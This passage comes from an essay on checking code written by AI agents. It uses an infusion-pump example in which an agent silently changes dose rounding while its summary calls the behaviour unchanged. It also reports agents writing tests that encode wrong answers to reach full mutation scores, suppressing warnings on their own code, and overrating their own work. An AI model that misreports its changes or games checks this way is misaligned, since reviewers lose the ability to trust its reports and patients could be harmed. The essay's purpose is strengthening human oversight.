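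It does suggest that one reviewer is not enough. If two reviewers each had an independent 50% chance of catching a fault, they would both miss it a quarter of the time. But two reviewers who have only worked with adult doses are not independent, because the same gap in their knowledge would make both miss the pump's fault.

### Duplicated code that reviewers may not notice

Some problems are hard to see in a pull request because they depend on code outside it. An agent asked to accept limits in milligrams could leave the old capping routine alone and write a second one beside it. The new lines might look fine, but if an engineer later fixed a rounding error in one routine without knowing about the other, the pump would still have the error.

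In *More Code, Less Reuse*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents duplicate code more than people do. They used a model that turns each function into a list of numbers, so that functions doing similar things get similar lists even when they are written differently. For each pull request, they compared every new function with every existing one and kept the highest similarity score. The average was 0.2867 for agents and 0.1532 for people, a ratio of 1.87. The scores measure similarity, so 0.2867 doesn't mean that 29% of the code was duplicated.

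All 617 pull requests in that comparison came from a single Python project, crewAI. Conventional measures, such as lines added and code complexity, differed little between agents and people.

The researchers also used software to classify the emotion in review comments from a larger set of 3,858 pull requests. Comments on agents' work expressed less anger and disgust and were more often neutral or joyful, but also more often sad. They conclude that plausible-looking code may make reviewers less careful. I find the duplication result more convincing than this explanation. The two results come from different sets of pull requests, a polite reviewer can still be strict, and nobody checked whether reviewers had noticed the duplicates.

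### Who bears the cost of review

Agents reduce the effort of writing code more than the effort of checking it. For *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) surveyed 239 practitioners in 31 countries, most of whom had reviewed at least ten AI-written pull requests. Since such pull requests became common in their projects, 77.8% had seen an increase in the number needing review, and 57.7% called the increase moderate or significant.

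Respondents mostly objected to doing work that the submitter had skipped. When asked what would make them postpone or skip reviewing an AI-written pull request, 64.9% chose a vague or generic description, 51.0% chose very large changes that nobody had broken up, and 51.0% chose missing tests for changed behaviour. The researchers call this skipped work "reviewability debt". Before starting a review, 66.5% wanted the tests to pass, and 41.8% wanted evidence that a known person would maintain the code.

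The survey asked how willing people were to accept a change without further explanation if it had passed its automated tests. If the change was described as leaving behaviour the same, 52.3% were likely or very likely to accept it from a human, but only 19.7% from an AI. This was the largest drop among the eight kinds of change in the survey. The agent's summary described its change to the pump's capping routine this way, and most of these respondents would have asked for more explanation.

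The true effect of AI authorship may be smaller, because the question about AI came second and referred specifically to *human* explanation. Respondents were also describing what they would do. At the customer-support company, reviewers approved about half of all pull requests without a comment.

A volunteer on an open-source project can refuse to review a badly prepared change, but a company employee with a release date approaching often can't. So a manager has to decide who prepares changes for review. The developer who set the task can do it with the least effort, because they already know what the change was for.

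### Comprehension audits

A reviewer can approve a change without understanding it. Bodkin and colleagues propose comprehension audits to test whether anybody understands it. They designed the audits for companies that use AI to do AI research, where they fear staff will lose track of what their agents are building.

Independent auditors choose a piece of work, which may span many pull requests, and study its code, design documents and decision records. They call in the people responsible at short notice, so nobody has time to rehearse answers. The meeting resembles a thesis defence and might last up to 90 minutes. Those responsible explain what the work does, why they designed it that way and how it can fail. They may use AI to find and display files but not to produce answers.

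The test applies to the team, so at least one member must be able to answer each important question. The auditors check whether the team understood the work when it approved it. They give a pass, a conditional pass or a failure. A failure halts every release that depends on the work until the team has fixed the gap in its understanding, and a department with repeated failures can lose its authority to release anything. Teams can appeal, and managers may not hold the result against individuals in performance reviews.

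The audits check only a sample of the work, so they work best when the problem is widespread. If a quarter of a company's work would fail an audit, the chance that 17 randomly chosen pieces all pass is 0.75 to the power of 17, or less than 1%. If only 5% would fail, the company needs 90 audits for the same confidence. At 90 minutes each, that is 135 hours of meetings, plus preparation. Auditors can get by with fewer audits if they choose work that looks risky, such as large changes with few review comments.

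Nobody has piloted the idea yet, and its designers leave its use in ordinary software engineering to further research. It looks more practical for a pump maker than for an AI laboratory, because only a small part of a pump's code can hurt a patient.

If an auditor had asked the pump team why limits used to round down, the team might have had no answer, and the release would have stopped. But a developer could have replied confidently that rounding to the nearest step is more accurate. That answer shows a good understanding of the code but a poor understanding of the hazard, and an auditor who knew nothing about doses for newborns might have accepted it.

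### What a review of the pump change should contain

Even *The End of Code Review* (2026), which argues that agents should take over most inspection, would still require human approval for high-risk changes and for regulated code "where a named human must bear legal accountability". The pump's dosing code is both high-risk and regulated. The studies above don't test a complete review procedure, but they give a fair idea of what the pump's review lacked.

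A line limit alone would not have helped, because the pump change was far shorter than the 500 lines at which Zhong and colleagues class a change as large. The project also needed to limit each pull request to one purpose. The task was to accept new units, so the change to the rounding belonged in a separate pull request with its own reason, and the reviewer should have sent the combined version back.

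The reviewer also needs the requirement, the design document and the old routine open beside the new code. Before reading the agent's summary or tests, she should work through one difficult case by hand. For the newborn's drug, a few minutes with a calculator would show that the new cap is above the permitted maximum.

She may not think of that case unprompted, which is the reason for a hazard checklist. Someone who knows the product's hazard analysis should write it, with help from clinical staff. For dosing code it could ask:

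- What are the lowest and highest limits that any ward uses?
- What happens to a limit that falls between two motor steps, or below the first one?
- If the code rounds a number, is the error in the safe direction?
- What does the pump do if the drug's concentration is missing, zero or in the wrong unit?
- Does the change alter anything the task did not mention?

The company has to set aside time for all this before it decides how much work to give its agents. Suppose a proper review of a change to dosing code takes 45 minutes, and four qualified reviewers can each spare 90 minutes a day. They can review eight changes a day. If the agents produce twelve, the queue grows by four a day until the company slows the agents down or trains more reviewers. He and colleagues recommend setting targets for the coverage and depth of review alongside targets for output, and deciding in advance which changes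 may skip human review. Changes to dosing code should never skip it.

Finally, the reviewer must be able to refuse. She should not be the person who set the task, her refusal should block the merge, and she should be able to call in someone who knows how the ward uses the pump. Her employer can undermine this with a badly chosen target. Management at the customer-support company measured progress in merged pull requests, and under such a measure a reviewer who rejects a change lowers a colleague's score. A pump maker that wants such a target should not count dosing code.

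## Checking code by tests, proofs and AI reviewers

Because reviewers have limited time, some experienced developers have stopped reading the code their agents write. Robert C. Martin, who wrote *Clean Code*, a well-known guide to writing readable programs, announced on 23 July 2026 that his strategy was to "not read any of the code written by my agents". He relied instead on what he called "extreme constraints", including several kinds of test, quality metrics and mutation testing. Noqta's *Uncle Bob's AI Workflow* (2026) quotes him comparing AI-written code to compiler output, which he doesn't review either.

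### Whether anyone has to read the code

Martin's practice kept changing. *Uncle Bob Stopped Reading the Code* (Goldsmith, 2026) reports that in August he still "barely" looked at the code, but described the work as hard and focused. He ran the program, had one agent diagnose the problems, and had others fix them, audit the fixes and repair whatever the audit found. By October he had "walked back on his harness use", according to *Releasing AI-generated software* (Seemann, 2026). The harness is the apparatus around the agents, so this doesn't establish that Martin had gone back to reading code.

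In *No-Look Coding and the Five Stages of Grief*, Kindel (2026) reports building or upgrading five products in 120 days without seeing a line of code. Kindel reviews the written specification most closely, then the automated checks, then the running product, and opens the code only when something seems odd. Kindel also deletes the first working version and has an AI rewrite the product from the specification and tests. The products Kindel names are not safety-critical. A pump maker that worked this way would have to verify all the code again after each rewrite.

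Other developers insist on reading every line. Kindel attributes this to grief over skills that have lost their value, but that is a guess about their motives and doesn't answer their argument. A better reason, given by a commenter on Kindel's post, is that a compiler turns the same source into the same program by published rules, and an AI model doesn't. Reading can also catch errors that tests miss, because a test covers only the cases somebody thought of. A reader can notice a change to the rounding that nobody thought to test, although the pump's reviewer read the code and missed it.

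Seemann first reacted to Martin by asking how anyone could know that unread code was correct. He then reflected that reading code had never been foolproof, and he now sees no inherent barrier to a process run entirely by AI, provided it makes fewer errors than people do. He doesn't claim that such a process exists yet. He still worries about responsibility, because he expects courts to look for the person who signed off on the release, however elaborate the checks were.

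An aircraft maker could not simply follow Martin in not reading the code, because DO-178C sets objectives for the source code itself at Level C and above. For everyone else, the case for not reading the code depends on what the other checks can establish.

| Method | What a good result establishes | Would it expose the pump's rounding fault? |
|---|---|---|
| Tests | The code gives the expected answers for the chosen inputs | Yes, if a limit falls between two motor steps and the expected answer is right |
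| Coverage | The tests ran the lines or decisions counted | No |
| Mutation testing | The tests fail when a tool plants small faults | It would show that no test depends on the rounding |
| Static analysis | The code has none of the flaws the tool looks for | Probably not |
| Formal proof | The code has a stated property for every permitted input | Yes, if someone states the right property |
| AI review | A model found nothing it considered serious | Possibly |

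### Tests that share the code's mistake

The agent's tests for the pump used only limits that needed no rounding. Suppose the developer notices and asks the agent to add a test with a limit of 0.16 millilitres an hour. The agent treats rounding to the nearest step as correct, so it writes 0.2 as the expected answer. The routine returns 0.2 and the test passes.

This test checks the right input against the wrong answer, which makes it worse than no test. If an engineer later corrects the routine to round down, the test will fail, and the engineer may conclude that the correction is wrong. Someone therefore has to work out the expected answers from the requirement, without looking at the code. The requirement is that the pump must never exceed the maximum dose rate, so the expected answer for 0.16 is 0.1.

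Test coverage can't show whether tests check that code works correctly. It "measures execution, not verification", according to Trail of Bits' *Mutation testing for the agentic era* (2026). The security firm, which was announcing its own mutation-testing tools, says that mutation testing exposed a serious flaw in a financial system that coverage figures had missed. The flaw would have let attackers drain funds, according to the firm.

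Mutation testing measures how well tests detect faults. A tool plants a fault by making one small change to the code, such as turning a plus into a minus, and runs the tests again. If any test fails, the fault has been caught. The tool repeats this many times and reports the share of faults caught. VirtusLab's *Mutation testing agent validation*, a vendor's page, cites a component whose tests ran every line but caught only 61% of the planted faults.

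In the pump's code, the tool might replace rounding to the nearest step with rounding down. Both versions give the same answers for limits of 5.0 and 12.5, so the change survives. In this case the "planted fault" is the correct code, which the tool can't detect. But its survival shows that the tests don't distinguish between the two kinds of rounding, and a person who asks which one is right will find the error. If the company instead tells an agent to write tests until no planted fault survives, the agent can add the test that expects 0.2, which brings the score to 100% while the pump still overdoses newborns.

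Property-based testing offers some protection. The tester states a rule, and a tool checks it on many generated inputs. For the pump, the rule could be that the cap multiplied by the drug's concentration never exceeds the maximum dose rate. If the generated limits are equally likely to end in any hundredth of a millilitre, half of them round up and break the rule. The chance that ten random limits all miss the fault is 0.5^10, or about 0.1%. Seemann, who published a series of articles on the technique in autumn 2026, finds it hard to think of good rules that don't repeat the code's logic. Safety-critical software has an advantage because its hazard analysis already contains such rules.

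### Static analysis

A static analyser would probably accept the pump's rounding, but it might warn that the routine divides by the drug's concentration without first checking for zero, which is a different fault worth catching.

Agents may make these tools more useful. *Fragments* (2026), a column on the programmer Martin Fowler's website, describes experiments in which agents worked through every warning, which people tend to skimp on. *Maintainability sensors for coding agents* describes a set-up that also lets the agent suppress a warning it judges unimportant or slightly raise a limit on complexity. Each exception stays visible in the code for a person to review. That seems reasonable for tidiness rules, but for dosing code a person should approve the exception before the change can be merged. Otherwise the agent decides which warnings about its own work to ignore.

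### What a proof covers

A formal proof covers every permitted input, which no set of tests can do. SPARK, a restricted form of the programming language Ada, has long been used in aerospace to produce such proofs. Engineers write a contract for each routine, stating what must be true before it runs and what must be true afterwards. A tool then tries to prove that the code meets the contract. The tool can also prove that some errors, such as division by zero, cannot occur, even without a description of what the routine is meant to do.

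Let *L* be the pump's true limit in millilitres an hour and *C* the cap that the routine returns. The contract must require *C* ≤ *L*. The faulty routine returns 0.2 when *L* is 0.16, so the proof fails. But a routine that always returned zero would meet this condition, and the pump would never deliver any drug. The engineer therefore has to add a second condition, *L* − *C* < 0.1, so that the cap is the highest motor step that doesn't exceed the limit.

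An agent can also draft contracts. If it misread the task, it might write that *C* must be within 0.05 of *L*. The faulty routine meets that contract for every input, so the tool would prove it correct. An engineer who accepts a proof therefore has to read the contract, even if she doesn't read the code.

The proof also covers nothing beyond the program's text. It would still hold if a nurse entered the wrong concentration, the motor moved further than its documentation specifies, or the compiler introduced an error.

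Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tried to make proof usable by developers who have never learned it. In their system FORGE, published in June, developers write a description of the product and a numbered list of requirements, and never see the mathematics. Claude Opus 4.8, working through Claude Code, writes Java in a restricted style that other software can translate into mathematical models. Three verification tools check the models, and the system turns each failure into an instruction for the next attempt.

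The method was tested on a ground robot, a safety controller for an underwater vehicle, and a robot that searches for chemical leaks. All 15 runs passed every check within two or three rounds. Without feedback, none of 30 first drafts passed. In another 15 runs, the agent could see errors from the compiler and the translation software but not the verification results, and every run ended with code that failed at least one verifier.

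This is good evidence that the feedback works, but "none of 30" makes the first drafts sound worse than they were. Eleven didn't compile, and all ten for the ground robot contained the same clash with a reserved word. Neither problem shows how often a first draft would have been dangerous.

FORGE also proves less than its term "fully verified code" might suggest. Its checks cover properties such as whether the controller can get stuck in a state it cannot leave. It derives each step's contract from the Java code itself, so a wrong limit in the code could also appear in the contract. A separate check links requirements to code, but Wei and colleagues acknowledge that it finds missing features, not incorrect ones. They also have not shown that the models always mean the same as the Java. They conclude that FORGE produces evidence for a human engineer to review, "not evidence to be trusted unexamined".

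An early version of FORGE sometimes produced empty proofs. It generated the condition "true", which any program satisfies, so the tools passed it. Wei and colleagues rewrote the templates and added an audit that rejects such conditions. Anyone who receives a proof from a supplier should ask for the same check.

### How many bugs AI reviewers find

The best recent measurement of AI reviewers comes from *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, an October 2026 study by researchers at Microsoft and Carnegie Mellon University. They collected 1,000 past pull requests that each contained a bug people later confirmed, drawn from 98 open-source projects. Human reviewers had caught half of these bugs before the merge, and people found the rest afterwards. AI reviewers examined each change without being told that it contained a bug, and listed their findings in order of severity. A panel of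 three models then judged whether any finding matched the known bug.

Claude Opus 5 did best, listing the bug among its top five findings in 71.9% of cases, at an average cost of $2.97 a review. It found 79.6% of the bugs that human reviewers had caught and 64.2% of those they had missed. Scores rose quickly, from 47.7% for Claude Opus 4.6, the current version in February, to 71.9% for Opus 5 by July.

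Performance fell by up to 25.5% on 800 further changes from two private repositories at one company. This result is more relevant to a pump maker, whose code is also private. In the private code, 23% of the bugs were visible in the changed lines, compared with 46% in the open-source code. Finding the rest required knowing the project or running the program.

Several conditions made a miss more likely:

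- The change was large, or mixed several kinds of file.
- The change was itself a bug fix, perhaps because the reviewer concentrated on whether the fix worked.
- The bug was minor, or concerned ease of use and not function.
- The evidence for the bug lay outside the changed lines.

Most reviews that missed the bug had opened the file that contained it. Across the models, 96% of reviews opened that file, but only 56% identified the bug. The reviewers mostly read and searched, and ran code in only about 8% of their steps.

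The AI reviewers could also be misled. In one case, every model approved a faulty condition because a code comment and the description of the change both stated what it was *supposed* to do. The summary of the pump's pull request could mislead a reviewer in the same way, since it describes the capping behaviour as unchanged. The pull request is otherwise an easy case, because it is short and the changed lines show the new rounding. An AI reviewer might well have caught the rounding, especially without the summary.

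The benchmark doesn't measure false alarms. Opus 5 listed about six findings per review, and nobody checked whether the ones that didn't match the known bug were correct. The researchers conclude that a project can skip human review only for narrow, low-stakes changes, and that a person should make the final decision on anything consequential.

### Wrong code that passes its tests

Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) measured false alarms in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* In November they gave three newer Claude models 90 patches (small code changes) that AI agents had written for Django, a framework for building websites. Every patch had passed the ordinary tests of a well-known benchmark, but 55 were wrong and 35 correct according to stricter tests and a further check of the labels. Each model reviewed each patch at three effort settings, which control how much work it does before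 answering. The models could also write and run their own tests.

| Model | Effort | Wrong patches accepted | Correct patches rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Low | 67% | 6% |
| | Medium | 47% | 6% |
| | High | 45% | 6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Low | 65% | 6% |
| | Medium | 60% | 9% |
| | High | 49% | 9% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Low | 78% | 6% |
| | Medium | 64% | 20% |
| | High | 51% | 11% |

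Even the best setting let through almost half of the wrong patches. In the benchmark results that Shen and colleagues used, one patch in six was wrong before review. At that rate, about one in eleven of the patches that Opus accepts at medium effort would be wrong. Two of the researchers work for Trust My Bot, whose product has an AI reviewer check code before every upload, so the result doesn't favor their business.

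The true failure rate may be much lower. For 32 of the 55 wrong patches, the original request may not have asked for the behaviour that the stricter test checks, so accepting them may have been defensible. Only six patches clearly broke a stated requirement, and Opus at medium or high effort accepted one of them. Six is too few for a reliable rate, and a model sorted the patches into these groups without a person checking its work. The pump's fault would belong with these six only if the reviewer had been given the requirement about maximum dose rates.

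In 111 of the 290 reviews that accepted a wrong patch, the model's comments described the defect. A company that reads only the verdicts would miss these descriptions, so someone should also read the comments on accepted changes, at least for code that can hurt a patient.

The same AI reviewer is a weaker check at a lower effort setting, so an integrator should record the setting as well as the model's name. At low effort, Opus accepted 18 patches without any recorded reasoning, and six of them were wrong. Opus did almost as well at medium effort as at high, while the two smaller models improved noticeably at high.

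### What developers do with AI comments

Developers have to sort an automated reviewer's useful comments from the rest. *Automated Code Review In Practice* studied 4,335 pull requests in industry. According to the summary in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, developers acted on many of the automated comments but complained that others were faulty, unnecessary or irrelevant, and pull requests took longer to close on average.

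Sorting the AI's comments takes time even when most of them are sound. If a team's agents produce 12 changes a day and the AI reviewer makes six comments on each, people have 72 comments to judge, which takes 144 minutes at two minutes each. Four reviewers with 90 minutes a day each would spend 40% of their combined 360 minutes on this before looking for problems themselves. A company can ask for only the most serious findings, but it will then miss some bugs. In the benchmark, Opus 5's first finding matched the known bug in only about 42% of cases.

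### When two checks miss the same fault

An AI reviewer adds less to a human review when both tend to miss the same faults. Suppose the person misses 40% of faults and the AI misses 30%. If their misses are independent, 12% of faults get past both (0.4 × 0.3). But faults that are hard for people to find may also be hard for the AI. If the AI misses 60% of the faults the person missed, 24% get past both (0.4 × 0.6).

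The AI's score is the same in both cases. In the second case, it misses 24 of the 40 faults that the person missed and 6 of the 60 that the person caught, or 30 out of 100. A company therefore can't use separate accuracy figures for each reviewer to work out how good the combination is.

The October benchmark allows a rough check on real bugs. Opus 5 missed 20% of the bugs that human reviewers had caught and 36% of those they had missed, so the misses overlap. In total, 17.9% of the bugs got past both the human reviewers and Opus 5, compared with about 14% if their misses were independent. That overlap is much smaller than in the invented example. However, the human miss rate is artificial because the researchers chose equal numbers of caught and missed bugs, and nobody knows how many bugs remain undiscovered in those projects.

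Two AI reviewers can accept the same wrong patches more often than they would if their judgments were independent. In the Django study, Opus at medium effort accepted 26 of the 55 wrong patches and Haiku at high effort accepted 28. If their judgments had been independent, both would have accepted about 13 of the same patches, but they both accepted 21. Some of those acceptances may have been defensible, which would also lead the reviewers to agree.

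The evidence that mixing models from different companies improves AI code review is weak. In one benchmark, a single review by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol found 57.3% of the bugs. Pooling three reviews by that model raised this to 60.8%, while pooling reviews by three different models, one of them from Anthropic, gave 59.8%. The models all read the same code changes and descriptions.

Giving the checkers different information is more promising. The pump maker could hide the coding agent's summary from the AI reviewer and supply the hazard analysis instead. The human reviewer should write down her own concerns before reading the AI's comments, because the developers in Tufano and colleagues' experiment mostly looked at the parts of the code the AI had flagged. A third person, who has seen neither the code nor the agent's tests, can work out what results the code should produce.

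Using different kinds of checks also helps, since they tend to fail for different reasons. People and AI reviewers have somewhat different strengths. In the benchmark, people were better at spotting code that would be hard to maintain, and AI reviewers were better at spotting severe bugs and reliability problems. A bench test differs more, because its result doesn't depend on anyone's reading of the code. A technician can set a real pump to a limit of 0.16, try to enter 0.2, and see whether the pump rejects it, although someone still has to think of trying a limit that low.

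The company can measure how often its checks miss the same faults in its own code. It could plant 50 realistic faults in a copy of the pump's software, including some that only a person familiar with newborn care would recognise, and record which faults each check misses. A human reviewer who misses 20 and an AI reviewer that misses 15 would have about 6 misses in common if their misses were independent. If they have 12 in common, the company should change what one of them looks at before it pays for a third reviewer.

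## How agents should flag uncertainty and risky changes

All the checks described so far examine code after an agent has written it. The agent could also flag where reviewers should look. In the pump example, one sentence in the pull request would probably have been enough: "Limits used to round down and now round to the nearest step." The agent's summary instead described the capping behaviour as unchanged.

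### Three things worth reporting

An agent may have reason to doubt what the developer wanted or whether its code works. It can also report how much harm the code could do if it is wrong. A single label such as "medium risk" doesn't distinguish between these, so the person reading it won't know what to do.

| The agent reports | In the pump change | Suitable response |
|---|---|---|
| Doubt about the request | The task doesn't say how converted limits should round | A question before work starts, if different answers would lead to different code |
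| Doubt about the code | No test uses a limit between two motor steps | More tests, then a note in the pull request about anything still unchecked |
| Possible harm | The routine limits a drug dose | A note at the top of the pull request and review by a named person, however confident the agent is |

An agent can settle some doubts about a request without waiting for an answer. If the developer hasn't said what to call a new setting, for example, the agent can pick a name and mention it. It should ask when a wrong guess would be hard to notice or hard to undo, and a wrong guess about dose rounding is both.

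An agent should stop altogether if its next step can't be undone, or if it can't finish the task without breaking a rule. An update sent to pumps on the wards can't be undone, but opening a pull request can, because nothing reaches the product until someone merges it.

Possible harm needs its own row because an agent can make a harmful change without being uncertain about it. The pump's agent, for example, could easily have classed rounding to the nearest step as a harmless improvement and reported no doubts. Something other than the agent's confidence therefore has to trigger the check.

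### Whether agents ask

*SLR-Eval* (2026) points out that most coding benchmarks can't show whether an agent would ask about a flawed specification, because they supply a sound one and grade only the code. By September 2026, agents were solving 97% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, one of the best-known coding benchmarks. Even carefully written requests can have gaps. *TestJack* (2026) examined a benchmark whose creators had written and reviewed every prompt, and found that 29 of its 113 tasks left out a requirement that most models missed.

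*Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang et al., 2026) tested five combinations of model and agent software on routine operations work, such as deleting an old branch or restarting a service. The tests varied how clearly the instruction described the action and its target, and how much damage a mistake could do. Depending on the combination, agents asked a question in 1.7% to 44.5% of runs. In runs where an agent acted, it did what the user wanted and nothing more 67.9% of the time when the instruction identified the target exactly, but 8.6% of the time when the target was vaguest.

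Agents acted almost as often when a mistake would spread (64.0% of runs) as when it would be contained (65.5%). Ji and colleagues suggest this is because danger, unlike an unclear target, doesn't give an agent a specific missing fact to ask about. Most of the models were small or are now old, but the result is a reason not to rely on an agent to become more careful around dosing code.

How often an agent asks the user questions also depends on the software around the model. One model asked in 31.8% of runs in OpenAI's Codex and 10.5% in another tool, perhaps because Codex gives it a dedicated way to ask.

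The nearest parallel to the pump is a test of unstated rules. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) took 48 tasks, made one kind of information unclear or removed it, and ran every version with five models and four sets of agent software. With full information, agents followed the task's rules in 98.7% of runs. Without the rules, they still completed 77.5% of the tasks but followed the rules in only 4.7% of runs, and no run did both. Nobody had told the agents these rules, so they were hardly disobeying, and nobody had told the pump's agent that limits must round down either.

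The researchers then estimated how much the agents' questions could have helped, assuming that any agent that asked would have done as well as one with full information. When the goal was missing, the success rate would have risen from 12.5% to 36.6%. When the rules were missing, it would have risen only from zero to 3.2%, because agents seldom asked about them.

This is a strong reason for the pump maker to write the rule down. A comment beside the old routine, saying that the cap must round down so that it never exceeds the maximum dose, would probably have helped more than a general instruction to ask questions. The company can also tell its agents to ask before they change any existing behaviour that the task doesn't mention. That could have helped here, because the rounding was visible in the old code even though the reason for it wasn't.

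Agents that ask questions can still build software that fails its tests. In *SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), agents had to question a simulated client before building software based on real freelance jobs. The best performer, GPT-6 Astra, scored 87.5% on a test of what the client wanted, but only 67% of its programs passed all their acceptance tests. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports an Anthropic study of everyday use, in which Claude Code stopped to ask on complex tasks more often than people interrupted it. That is encouraging, but the finding concerns complex tasks, and the pump change was a simple one.

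A useful question offers a choice that someone can settle quickly. "Are there any other requirements?" is easy to answer with "no". It is much better to ask, "Existing limits round down to a motor step. Should limits converted from milligrams do the same?" The developer may not know the answer but can probably find someone who does.

### What "90% sure" is worth

An agent is well calibrated when its stated confidence matches how often it is right. If it says it is 90% sure about each of 100 changes, about 90 should be correct. If only 60 are correct, it is overconfident by 30 percentage points.

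*An Empirical Study of Security Calibration in Large Language Models for Code* (Siddiq, Rahman and Santos, 2026) defines expected calibration error, a common measure, as the average gap between confidence and accuracy across bands of confidence. Suppose an agent states 95% confidence in 60 changes, of which 45 (75%) are right, and 70% confidence in another 40, of which 26 (65%) are right. The gaps are 20 and 5 points. Weighting each gap by its share of the changes gives an error of 0.6 × 20 + 0.4 × 5 = 14 points, usually written as 0.14.

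Agents have done much worse than that on difficult code. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) had three models from late 2025 attempt 100 programming tasks. A second agent running the same model then estimated the chance that each finished patch was correct.

| Model | Average estimate | Patches that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% |
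| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% |

A company could correct for this overconfidence by subtracting 38 points from every GPT estimate. The average would then be right, but the company still couldn't tell which patches to trust, because good and bad ones received similar scores. Given one correct patch and one faulty one, GPT-5.2-Codex rated the correct one higher about 58% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

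Telling the second agent to look for bugs before giving an estimate cut the share of faulty patches that it rated at 70% or higher from 72% to 45%. In one case, a one-line fix failed after a reviewer without this instruction had given it an 85% chance of being correct. The reviewer told to look for bugs had noticed that another part of the program would still leave out the new information, and had given the fix a 25% chance. For GPT, though, the instruction lowered the scores of good and bad patches about equally, so it didn't make the agent better at telling them apart.

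*AgentTime* (2026) found that Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 overrated their own programs by an average of 20 points. Of two newer models, GPT-5.6 Sol also overrated its work, while Claude Opus 5 usually underrated its own by more than 10 points. On one project, both newer models guessed a score of about 70% but got 7% and 14.5% on hidden tests.

In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) tested ten agents, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, on pairs of correct and incorrect implementations. The agents judged correctness accurately 53% of the time. Seven accepted 77% to 95% of the incorrect code, while the three OpenAI models rejected 41% to 58% of the correct code. Claude models did better on the Django patches described earlier, so these rates depend heavily on the code being judged.

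Good calibration on general questions doesn't seem to carry over to other tests. In *ConfidenceBench* (2026), the best models had a calibration error of just under 0.07, close to a human tester's 0.053. But in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), which also tested question answering, GPT-5.6 Sol stated an average confidence of 98.5% for its most confident answers, though only 82.9% of them were right.

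Overconfidence may be worse in large code repositories. Siddiq and colleagues found that the share of GPT-4o-mini's output that was insecure despite a confidence of at least 80% was 16.9% for short programs and 83.2% for whole repositories. The two sets of tasks differed in kind and the model is old, so the size of the increase is weak evidence about current agents.

An integrator can still use confidence scores if it records how often the scored changes turn out to be right. If changes marked "95%" have been right 80% of the time in the integrator's own code of the same kind, reviewers should read "95%" as 80%. It also helps to flag uncertainty on particular lines, which is the aim of *Localized Calibrated Uncertainty in Code Language Models* (2025). A reviewer can act on "unsure about the rounding in line 14" far more easily than on an overall score.

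### When a question is worth its cost

Asking a person takes up their time, so an agent needs a rule for when to ask. The simplest rule is to ask when the probability of an error, multiplied by the harm it would cause, outweighs the burden of asking.

Suppose the pump change has a 0.2% chance of containing an error that injures a patient, and that compensation, a recall and legal costs would then come to €5 million. The expected loss is 0.002 × €5,000,000 = €10,000. If a question costs €200 in staff time and delay, the agent should ask.

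If the agent is overconfident and puts the probability at 0.02%, a tenth of its true value, it would calculate an expected loss of €1,000, which is still five times the cost of asking. It would skip the question only if it put the probability below 0.004%, or one in 25,000. For code that can injure someone, the agent should therefore ask under this rule across a very wide range of estimates.

Overconfidence does more damage when the stakes are moderate. If a change to the pump's settings screen has a 20% chance of causing an error that would cost €3,000 to fix, the expected loss is €600, so it is worth the agent asking a question first. An agent that wrongly puts the probability at 2% calculates an expected loss of €60 and proceeds without asking.

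An agent can also misjudge the harm, and by a much larger factor. If it doesn't know that the capping routine protects newborns, it might count only the €5,000 cost of an ordinary bug fix. The expected cost is then 0.2% × €5,000, or €10, so the agent doesn't ask. The manufacturer has the hazard analysis, so it should supply the figure for harm.

The rule assumes that the person will catch the error. If there is only a 50% chance of that, the question is worth €5,000 instead of €10,000, which doesn't change the decision here. The €5 million figure is used only to decide when to ask. It doesn't mean that a less costly injury would be acceptable.

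### Why most warnings are false alarms

Dangerous changes are rare, so even a fairly good warning system will mostly flag safe ones. Suppose a company makes 1,000 changes, of which 10 are dangerous. The agent flags 8 of those 10, along with 99 (10%) of the 990 safe changes. Of the 107 flagged changes a reviewer has to check, only 8, or about 7%, are dangerous.

On cost alone, the flags are still worth the money. Checking all 107 at €200 each costs €21,400 and gives the company a chance to stop eight dangerous changes. The weakness is that the reviewer sees about 12 false alarms for every real one and may start to dismiss them all. Ji and colleagues cite a report from Anthropic that users approve 93% of Claude Code's permission requests.

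A missing flag is not very reassuring either. Of the 893 changes the agent didn't mark, two are dangerous, or about 0.2%. In the pump calculation, the same probability was easily high enough to justify a question. A company therefore can't skip review of dosing code just because the agent didn't flag it.

One remedy is to use the flag only in code where dangerous changes are more common. If all 10 dangerous changes are among the 100 that touch dosing code, a flag with the same accuracy would catch 8 of them and wrongly mark 9 of the other 90. Of the 17 flagged changes, 8 (47%) would be dangerous, so reviewers would have good reason to take the flag seriously.

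Teams can also send weak warnings back to the agent before showing them to a person, because a false alarm wastes much less when the agent handles it. When Cuadron and Gupta told agents that correct work had failed, about 98% of the resulting repair attempts left the work still passing. Rejecting one correct submission in ten lowered the completion rate by at most 2 percentage points.

Real alarms helped the agents more when they were specific. For two models, naming the failed tests once helped about as much as repeating "verification failed" over three rounds of repair. But the repair attempts also broke some working code, so the company needs to rerun all the tests afterwards.

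### Fixed rules and risk scores

Agents judge harm poorly and give unreliable estimates of their own errors, so a manufacturer should decide in advance which code always needs a person's approval. For the pump, the list could include:

- every file in the dosing and alarm folders
- any function that converts units, rounds a number or compares a rate with a limit
- any function that those functions call
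- the expected answers in existing safety tests
- the list itself, and the settings that enforce it

The third item covers code that a list of folders would miss. The capping routine might use a shared rounding function that also formats numbers for the screen. An agent asked to tidy the display could alter that function and change the dose limits without opening the dosing folder. Ordinary analysis tools can trace which functions call which, so nobody has to maintain this item by hand.

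The company should enforce these rules in the repository's settings, where an agent can't overlook them as it might overlook an instruction. The size of a change is a poor guide to its risk. *sudo L7* (Heiner, Alrifai and colleagues, 2026) describes a task that asks an agent to correct a typo in a server configuration file. Applying this small correction could replace the component that distributes traffic among the servers, and the task tests whether the agent notices this and warns the user first.

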